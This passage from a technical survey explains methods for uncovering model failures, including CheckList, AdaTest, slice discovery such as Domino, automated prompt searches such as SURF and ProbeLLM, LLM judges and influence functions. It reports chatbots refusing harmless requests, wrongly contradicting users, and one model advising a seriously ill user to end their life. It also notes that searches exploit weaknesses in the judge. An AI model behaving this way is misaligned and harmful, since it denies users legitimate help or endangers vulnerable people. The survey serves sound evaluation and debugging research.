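These tests exposed failures that did not show up in ordinary test scores. Two research classifiers were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the standard test sentences that contain negation, but they failed 74% and 30% of cases like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

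CheckList can also expose social bias. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model passages of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the passage said the woman was not a doctor and the man was, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Only the names and the occupation differed, so a general difficulty with negation can't explain the gap.

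To measure what the method adds, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people to spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. They split the participants into three groups of six.

| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

The list, which is only a page of suggestions about where to look, accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. The groups were small and participants judged the severity of their own bugs, but a new rater got nearly the same totals. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment classifier thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though the product had already been through many rounds of testing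 and customer complaints.

In AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, a language model reads a few existing tests and proposes many more. The software runs them on the model under test, and a person reviews those that fail or nearly fail and keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round. Ten experts, working for eight minutes at a time, found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Many of the failures depended on tiny variations that few people would think to try. For example, a commercial classifier labeled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

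Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as when they typed their own examples. They always used AdaTest second, so practice helped, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. A search steered towards failures doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet them, so a team still needs the comparison on real data. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to images. The user describes a group of pictures in words, and the software retrieves matching ones from a very large public collection for the user to check.

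### Semantic slicing

The sixth step of the procedure requires finding every case of X, which is easy if X is "longer than 20 words" and hard if X is "formally worded". Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular projects on a site for sharing model evaluations and found that nearly all the slices relied on existing labels or on properties that a simple program can compute. Keyword searches are a poor way to find text by its meaning. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of those about the hotel's location. A longer list of phrases, written after reading 30% of the relevant reviews, still found only 65%.

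Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to find the texts that match a criterion the user supplies. For example, a team that suspects its abusive-comment detector misjudges comments about Muslims might supply "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, which the user can edit. In the most accurate automatic setting, a strong language model answers the question for eight sample texts, which then serve as worked examples for a smaller, cheaper model. The smaller model answers the question for every text in the dataset, and the texts that get a "yes" form the slice. For 6,000 comments this costs about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

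Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. The average F-score was about 72%, so the slices contained a fair number of mistakes. An imperfect slice can still reveal a weakness, but it will understate it if the slice's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's failures. Suppose a model fails on 25% of the true members and 10% of everything else, and 60% of the collected items are true members. The measured failure rate is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 19%, which is still well above 10%. If SemSlicer tends to miss the easy members, the slice will look worse than it is.

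The tool identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse than average, and raised one false alarm. Yang and colleagues tested each of the 26 slices at a significance threshold of 0.05, so about one could look weak by chance. Five of the seven also met a threshold of 0.01, so those five are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Language models as annotators

Unlike a classifier's error, which is a single wrong label, a language model's failures can be buried in a trace, the full record of an agent's messages, actions and results. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 traces of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps in total, too many for people to annotate unaided.

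Researchers now often build the categories by hand and leave much of the counting to a language model. For *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), two annotators read 50 traces to draft the categories, and pairs of annotators then labelled the full set and settled their disagreements. In *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, people agreed on the category definitions and a language model then applied them at scale. Experts independently labelled 50 traces and agreed with the model on 48. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model for every step. The model identifies the first major error in each wrong answer, gives it a short label, and merges the labels into categories.

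Raw agreement can make annotators look better than they are, because two people who rarely apply a label will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

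The difference was large in *AlphaDiana* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol marked which of 17 errors occurred in failed attempts at reasoning tasks. Each label required evidence, so a wrong final answer was not enough to infer a reasoning error. Two people labelled the same attempts, 42 of which could be compared, giving 714 yes-or-no decisions. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, so their kappa was only 0.47. The language model agreed with them 88.0% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.54. It could therefore replace either person about as well as the other person could, but this is a low standard. It found 55% of the errors that one person had marked and 75% of those that the other had marked.

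Agreement varies a great deal in other studies. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa between people and a language model was 0.72 on cases from the literature and 0.81 on cases from software projects. Two language models that classified the same failures for *BenchTrace* (2026) had kappas between 0.23 and 0.64, depending on the task. Agreement between people can also be low, and four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reached about 0.40 on one of their questions. Agreement seems to depend a lot on the category of failure. The annotators for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found failures easier to judge when they left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the agent's report, than when the annotators had to assess the quality of the agent's thinking.

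For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each trace and made the final decisions. The two people agreed closely, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but this may be partly because they had both seen the same draft.

A stronger check is to let people describe the failures before they see any categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this for systems in which several language models debate a question. Its categories came from 3,211 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors that people described this way fitted one of the detailed categories.

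Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both the successes and the failures, so a team that read only the failures might have tried to fix a fault that makes no difference to the outcome. The failures differed in how often mistakes persisted. A wrong framing of the question persisted despite correction in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Some of this gap is true by definition, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover.

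### What a human reader adds and misses

A person who reads the examples can discover that they asked the wrong question. Yang and colleagues worked with a researcher who wanted to compare a language model's judgements of social situations with those of different groups of people. The researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender and received many that merely contained "he" or "she". SemSlicer had followed the instruction correctly, but the researcher realised from reading the texts that the instruction should have been about imbalances of power. New slices on that subject showed that the model agreed much less with people over 40 when the imbalance concerned age, a pattern that was not visible in the full dataset.

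Who does the reading also matters. In a study by Ribeiro and Lundberg, people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that a content filter labeled toxic. They wrote some statements from their own point of view and some from the other side's. Other people who held the view expressed in each statement then judged whether they might post it themselves. They accepted statements about half as often when the writer had been imitating the other side. A team with no members from an affected group can therefore misjudge what counts as an error.

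People also overlook things. Yang and colleagues checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice but human annotators had left out, and concluded that 24 did belong. The annotators had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" in a comment about Christians. Language models miss things too. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), one found 61% of the passages that at least three of five human readers had marked as hard to follow. The human readers typically spent 85 seconds on a bad reply, so one person would need about 24 hours to read 1,000 of them.

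A team can describe a failure without knowing its cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports a case in which a system replied that its tools could not find a politician's country. One language model classified this reply as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. A team could not tell from either label whether to change the tools, the instructions or the training data.

People have to suspect a cause of errors before they can collect cases of it, and this is the hardest limitation to overcome by reading more examples. *iSEA* (2022) raises this objection to Errudite, whose users must think of a possible cause before they can write a query. The iSEA software instead starts by extracting groups of inputs with high error rates, and leaves people to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

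## Automatic search for groups of failures

Software can also look for weaknesses nobody suspected. In slice discovery, an algorithm finds groups of examples in a labelled test set on which the model does badly, and a person works out what the examples in each group have in common. This doesn't carry over directly to language models, because no fixed test set covers everything users might ask. Researchers therefore have one language model write new prompts for another, and steer the search towards prompts that make the second model fail.

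### How Domino groups errors

To be useful, a group must be one on which the model does clearly worse than on other data, and its members must share something a person can recognise. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors typically treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss patients who don't have one. A hospital would want to know about this group, but the X-ray archive may not record whether a drain is visible, so nobody can look up the cases directly.

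Their method, Domino, has three steps. It first turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP gives phrases embeddings too, so the embedding of a photograph of a sky is close to that of the word "sky". For medical data, the researchers used similar networks trained on scans or recordings paired with text.

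The second step forms the groups. Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden groups, and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. It maximises

ℓ = Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(S<sub>j</sub>) × P(z<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>) × P(y<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)<sup>γ</sup> × P(ŷ<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>,

where *i* runs over the examples and *j* over the groups. P(S<sub>j</sub>) is the share of the data in group *j*. The next factor is large when the embedding z<sub>i</sub> lies near the group's centre. The last two are large when the example's true label y<sub>i</sub> and the classifier's prediction ŷ<sub>i</sub> are common in the group. The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each example belongs to and recalculating what each group looks like.

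The weight γ determines how much the errors count relative to appearance. Suppose a bird detector wrongly reports a bird in a photograph of an empty sky. One group consists mainly of photographs of birds in flight. Only 10% of its members are labeled "no bird", and the detector predicts "bird" for 95%. Another group of the same size consists mainly of photographs of empty skies that the detector gets wrong. In this group, 90% are labeled "no bird", and the detector predicts "bird" for 90%. Suppose also that the photograph's embedding fits the first group five times as well as the second.

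With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the first group is favored 5 to 1. With γ = 1, the first group scores 5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the second 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the photograph more probably belongs with the other false alarms. A very large γ would make appearance irrelevant and put all the false alarms together, however little they had in common.

In the third step, Domino names each group. It averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which removes what is typical of that class. It then picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands. For the empty skies, the phrase might be "sky".

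### Known slices as a test

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models with known weaknesses, so they built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case a model did badly on a slice for one of three reasons: the slice was rare in the training data, many of its labels were wrong, or the label was correlated with something else. Some models were real classifiers, and others were simulations in which the researchers could scatter all remaining errors at random, so they could be fairly sure there was no second weakness.

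Their measure, precision-at-10, is the share of the ten examples best fitting a discovered group that belong to the known slice. When a method returns several groups, only the best match counts. Domino accurately identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it chose was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the reason for the weakness.

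Domino did less well on slices caused by a correlation, which are the most relevant to dataset side effects. On these, a crude baseline that only sorts photographs by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model. This is plausible, because if a detector relies on the sky, its false alarms will mostly be photographs of empty sky, and a person looking through them can see the pattern. A team that suspects a spurious correlation could reasonably try the baseline first. On photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next best method.

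The choice of embedding also matters. Earlier methods often used the classifier's own internal activity, which gave scores almost 15 points lower than CLIP on real classifiers trained on photographs. The gap was much smaller for correlations. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its internal activity separates patients with drains from those without, but it may not represent a rare disease it has never learned to recognise.

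### Later methods

Other methods differ mainly in what they group. Spotlight looks for dense regions of the embedding space where the model's loss is high. GEORGE compresses the model's own embeddings to two dimensions and looks for clusters within each class. *HiBug2* (2025) tags the images before looking for groups. A GPT model proposes attributes and tags every image with them, and the software then reports combinations of tags with high error rates. The tags describe each group, but some of them are wrong.

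The most recent of these methods, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts properties people can understand, such as "dark wings" or "medium size", and then predicts the label from those properties alone. *CB-SLICE* takes the examples the model gets wrong and finds the properties that most influence its predictions, by setting each one to "present" or "absent" and measuring how far the prediction moves. It then clusters the mistakes by the model's scores for these properties. It names each cluster after the properties whose change would do most to move its members into another cluster, so the name refers to properties the model actually used.

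Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four image datasets with known weak groups. In Waterbirds, for example, land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, and the weak groups are the exceptions. The figures below are precision-at-10 for one version of the concept bottleneck model. K-means is a standard clustering method that does not take errors into account.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
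|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage in this comparison because its list of properties always included the one behind the weakness. Konforti and colleagues added the background to the properties for Waterbirds and "red" to those for the digits, where the colour was the spurious clue. A team facing an unforeseen side effect may not have the relevant property on its list. CB-SLICE also can't analyse ordinary networks. On those, Domino had the highest score on three of the four datasets.

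CB-SLICE found weaknesses that the researchers had not planted. The digit model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In Waterbirds, the model misclassified some land birds because it wrongly judged them to be medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The model classified roughly 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background, which the dataset was designed around, doesn't fully explain its mistakes.

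Precision-at-10 ignores everything after the tenth example, so it can make a group look purer than it is. With an ordinary network on Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.53, but only 5% of the examples in the matching groups belonged to the known slices. Someone might guess the problem from the first ten pictures, but a team that collected the whole group for retraining would get mostly other pictures. Counting only the best match also favors methods that return many groups. If 10% of the data belonged to the known slice, the best of 20 random sets of ten would score about 0.30 on average.

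*HiBug2* points out that scores from different studies are hard to compare because the methods have such different workflows. The test datasets are also rather similar. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that most cover whole-image classification with a simple spurious correlation, so they miss failures that depend on how objects in a picture relate to each other.

Methods that search combinations of properties will also find many extreme groups by chance. One search in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) found a group of long-document questions with a 93% error rate, defined by three conditions: no long context, a large overlap in wording between question and context, and few names. The paper treats such groups as candidates and warns that a long combination is not evidence that each condition helps explain the errors. These candidates also need the test on fresh examples described in the previous section.

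### Can people draw the right conclusion from a group?

Most evaluations of slice discovery compare the groups it finds with known answers. In practice, someone has to look at a group and say what is wrong with the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained an ordinary classifier to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no errors in it. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the photographs in which the classifier had missed the object.

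Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 of the 60 groups without knowing where the groups came from. For each group they saw the 20 most typical pictures, described the kind of picture on which the model did badly, and marked the pictures that fitted their description. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

The researchers then retrieved other pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model detected the object at least 20 percentage points less often than usual. They found enough pictures to test 136 hypotheses.

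| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but PlaneSpot's could be. The test may also have favored Domino, because the researchers retrieved the pictures with CLIP, which Domino uses to form its groups.

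Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and the participants had no obvious way to tell which. Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the pictures in a group, even though such groups look convincing. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose the model misses the skis in 20% of all photographs, and also in 20% of the 100 photographs taken on chairlifts. Chairlifts then don't make the model any more likely to fail. But the 20 failures on chairlifts look alike and have the same true and predicted labels, so an algorithm can easily group them together. A person who sees these 20 pictures, without the 80 chairlift pictures the model got right, will naturally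 conclude that chairlifts confuse the model. The same confusion between P(X | error) and P(error | X) misleads people who read errors by hand, but the algorithm makes the evidence look much stronger.

People also interpreted the same group differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% they gave three different descriptions. Several participants asked to see more pictures, and one wanted to retrieve others that fitted the description to test it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve such pictures, and should look first for ones that contradict the user's hypothesis.

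### Searching with new prompts

Slice discovery needs a large set of inputs with known correct labels, which a chatbot's developers rarely have. Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), a search tool for this situation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so they could use it on commercial chatbots.

The user begins with a rubric, a written description of one kind of failure and what counts as an instance of it. Under the rubric for wrongly contradicting the user, for example, denying that John F. Kennedy was assassinated is a severe violation. Replying that the Earth is "an oblate spheroid" when asked if it is round is a moderate violation, and correcting a false claim is not a violation.

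SURF also needs a stock of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query is about cars". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract them from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data. Each round of the search then goes as follows:

1. The software draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
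2. The model under test answers the prompts.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. Above 70, the answer is a clear failure that a user would find unwarranted.
4. The software adds the results to a buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far.
5. It recalculates how likely it is to draw each attribute in the next round.

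In the first round all attributes are equally likely. After that, the weight of an attribute *a* is

w(*a*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub> × 1[*a* ∈ A<sub>j</sub>],

where s<sub>j</sub> is the score of prompt *j* in the buffer and the last factor is 1 if *a* was one of that prompt's attributes and 0 otherwise. If "asks a yes-or-no question" belongs to two prompts with scores of 90 and 80, and "is about cars" to one prompt with a score of 40, their weights are 170 and 40. The next round draws the first attribute about four times as often.

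The search typically runs for up to 20 rounds. Murray and colleagues run about 15 searches in parallel because each tends to converge on different attributes. If every search runs all 20 rounds, this takes 108,000 prompts for one model and one kind of failure, too many to write by hand.

Some of the odder failures are behaviours that would be fine in another context. GPT-5.1 answered a short text about what to do in different weather ("if it's sunny, go for a walk") with a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with ordinary web code, apparently because its function names contained the words "voucher" and "invoice". Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle.

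For each model and each kind of failure, Murray and colleagues reported the percentage of the top 75 results that violated the rubric. The models were current in early 2026.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
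| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures describe the worst prompts a long search could find, so they don't show how often ordinary users see such failures. A figure of 100 means the search filled its list with harmless requests that the model refused. A low figure is harder to interpret. The figure for mathematics may be low because the models rarely use it out of place, or because SURF is bad at finding the cases where they do. Murray and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

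A search this large could also collect answers that went wrong once by chance. To check, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. Outside mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent and rewording lowered it only slightly, so most of these failures are repeatable.

One of them shows how hard it can be to describe what triggers a failure. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It rejected most small sums in this form. Murray and colleagues then tried dozens of versions of "Is 2+5=7?", 20 times each. Haiku answered no every time to "Is this true: 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or to versions with the numbers written as words. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the wording,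 so someone who tried only one or two versions could easily have concluded that the fault didn't exist or that it affected every sum.

The tests used the models without the long instructions that companies add to their own chatbots. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions before the prompts, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. SURF also checks only the first answer in a conversation, so it can't find problems that build up over several exchanges.

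### Searching with questions that have known answers

A search can avoid some of the judge's difficulties by using only questions with a definite answer. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A language model then writes new questions, either on a topic that the search has not covered or by making a small change to an existing question, such as swapping a name. It uses web search and a Python interpreter to work out the correct answers.

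The search arranges the questions in a tree, with each new question below the one that prompted it. To decide where to continue, it gives each question *v* below a question *u* the score

p̂(*v*) + β √(log N(*u*) / N(*v*)),

where p̂(*v*) is the share of failures among the questions already derived from *v*, and N counts how often the search has continued from a question. The second term favours questions that the search has hardly explored. Suppose N(*u*) is 50 and β is 0.5. A question with 10 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.5 + 0.22 = 0.72. One with no failures in a single attempt scores 0 + 0.99 = 0.99, so the search tries it next.

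ProbeLLM then groups the individual failures. It embeds each question together with a short description of the tested model's mistake, so two questions on the same topic can end up in different groups if the mistakes differ. A language model reads some typical failures, some failures at the edge of the group, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, and then names the group. The correctly answered questions partly solve the problem that Johnson and colleagues found, because they show where the weakness stops. A full solution would also measure the failure rate on new questions that fit the group's description.

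The 12 language models answered between 31% and 90% of the generated questions incorrectly, depending on the model and the starting test. Many of these errors didn't form a pattern. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of the cases didn't fit into any group. GPT-5.2, tested separately, failed on 29% of its questions on average, and its failures formed only five groups, including one on a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

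Some of the apparent failures are probably due to wrong reference answers. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge every time but considered only about 94% of the reference answers correct. If that share applied to GPT-5.2's questions, and GPT-5.2 correctly answered the ones with wrong reference answers, about 6 of its 29 failures per 100 questions would not be real. When other models wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to fail on 32% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those from Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model. Llama may have written harder questions, but it seems more likely that more of its reference answers were wrong.

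Huang and colleagues also used the failures to repair two models. They trained the models on a mixture of questions the models had got wrong and questions they had got right, rewarding correct answers. The questions they had got right were meant to keep the models from forgetting what they could already do. Accuracy on other error-prone questions rose as the training set grew to between 150 and 200 examples, then fell slightly, perhaps because many of the additional failures were nearly the same. Accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed about the same.

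This is encouraging because a few hundred examples are cheap to produce, at less than ten cents each. But the error-prone test questions came from the same kind of search, and ProbeLLM selected them because the original model mostly got them wrong. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and the question is selected after a wrong answer, the model will tend to do better on a second attempt even without training. The improvement could therefore be smaller on newly written questions about the same weaknesses.

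### A catalogue of unexpected behaviour

In July 2026 the research organisation Transluce published the largest public collection of failures found in this way. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for prompts that cause harmful, false or otherwise inappropriate answers. The collection contains over 175,000 annotated conversations, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns.

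Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as making up a name for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Other behaviours are dangerous, such as when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a seriously ill user worried about the cost to their family that they should end their life, and then gave the number of a crisis line in the same answer.

The researchers used two kinds of search. One needs access to the model's internals and gradually changes a prompt until the behaviour appears. The other generates and tests a very large number of prompts. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The rates range from 1% of answers to nearly all of them. A 1% rate is easy to miss if each question is tested only once, but a service that receives the same kind of question 10,000 times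 a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

### Dependence on the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be unreliable in a search for rare failures. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 prompts causes a failure, and that the judge flags every failure but also 1% of the good answers. Out of 100,000 prompts, it will flag 100 failures and 999 good answers, so about nine in ten of its flags will be wrong.

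The search can amplify the judge's errors. In SURF, an attribute gains weight whenever its prompts get high scores, even undeserved ones, so if the judge has a weakness, the search will move towards prompts that exploit it. Chowdhury and colleagues saw this happen with their first rubric for self-harm, under which the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They found that automated searches often exploit such weaknesses, especially when the real behaviour is hard to elicit.

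To fix this, they had people check the conversations that the search had found, instead of a random sample. Whenever a person disagreed with the judge, a language model revised the rubric, and this continued until the people and the judge agreed consistently. The final rubrics are series of yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for interpretation than a single overall score. Checking the judge this way takes more human work, but it tests the judge on the cases where it is most likely to fail. Murray and colleagues' resampling test shows that an answer recurs and gets the same verdict, but a biased judge will repeat its mistakes, so that test can't replace the human checks.

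The judge can also share a blind spot with the model being tested. Gemma 4 31B was the judge for WeirdChat and one of the six models in the catalogue. Murray and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and also used it as a judge. It had the lowest rates of refusals and wrong contradictions, but the highest rate of unneeded code among the commercial models, so there is no consistent sign that it favoured itself. Adding a second judge from another company would be a fairly cheap way to check for shared blind spots.

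### Knowing which failure to look for

With these searches, researchers don't have to guess which inputs will cause failures, but they still need some idea of what the failures will be. Domino needs correct labels, ProbeLLM needs questions with correct answers, and SURF needs a rubric. Like the forecasts described earlier, a SURF search can miss a failure that nobody has named.

A broader rubric, such as "the answer does not suit the question", would catch more unexpected failures. It would also cause more false alarms, because the judge would have more freedom to flag answers that are merely unusual. A sensible compromise is to start with a broad rubric, read what the search finds, and write narrower rubrics for the failures that turn out to be real. A person who reads the results can also notice problems that the rubric doesn't mention.

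Another limit is that SURF takes its attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts, so it searches the kinds of request that appear there and may miss a trigger that occurs only in another company's data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools of this kind can give developers a false sense of security, since they may miss an important slice. They advise teams to keep running ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

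Finding a failure also doesn't explain what caused it. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why DeepSeek-V4-Flash switches to Russian, and they published the catalogue partly so that others could investigate, for example by looking for the source in the training data. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data because the data are secret. Tülu 3's data are public, and Murray and colleagues built a companion tool, TURF, that searches them for the examples behind a failure.

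## Tracing failures to training data and correcting the data

TURF is one of several methods of data attribution, the task of estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so most research on attribution is about predicting the result without retraining.

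### Influence functions

The best-known method is the influence function, which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted from statistics. It estimates how a model's weights would shift if one training example counted very slightly less, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Suppose training has found the weights θ\* that minimise the average loss over *n* examples. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

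(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ).

Setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z* completely. At the minimum, the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, written ∇) is zero:

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ∇*L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>ε</sub>) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ<sub>ε</sub>) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* × dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*).

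*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying dθ/dε by −1/*n* gives the shift in the weights when *z* disappears. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the loss on a test input *z*′ gives the influence estimate:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*z*′, θ\*)<sup>T</sup> × *H*<sup>−1</sup> × ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*).

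The last factor, the training gradient, gives the direction in which *z* pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The test gradient then gives the effect of that change on the test loss. A positive result means that removing *z* would raise the test loss, so *z* supports the answer used as the target. To trace a failure, a team can use the model's wrong answer as the target. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) scores the training examples of text classifiers against the model's prediction in this way, so a positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in that prediction.

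A model with a single weight shows how the formula works. The model predicts the same number θ for every input, and its loss is half the squared difference between θ and the true number, so training sets θ to the average of the training numbers. Suppose there are 100 training numbers with an average of 5, one of them is 25, and the test number is 3. The test gradient is 5 − 3 = 2, the training gradient for the 25 is 5 − 25 = −20, and *H* is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 25 will change the test loss by 2 × 1 × (−20) / 100 = −0.40. Actually removing it lowers the average to 4.80 and the test loss from 2.00 to 1.62, a change of −0.38.

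Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified digit and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also showed why the Hessian is necessary. Without it, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, but many of them made that image harder to recognise.

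### Where the estimate breaks down

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is normally true of a neural network, and the estimates often match retraining badly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts and found that three account for most of it:

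- Retraining starts from new random weights, whereas the formula describes what happens near the present ones. A network has many equally good solutions, so a new run can end up at a different one.
- Researchers add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this holds the weights close to their present values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Part of the change after retraining then comes from training for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing example.

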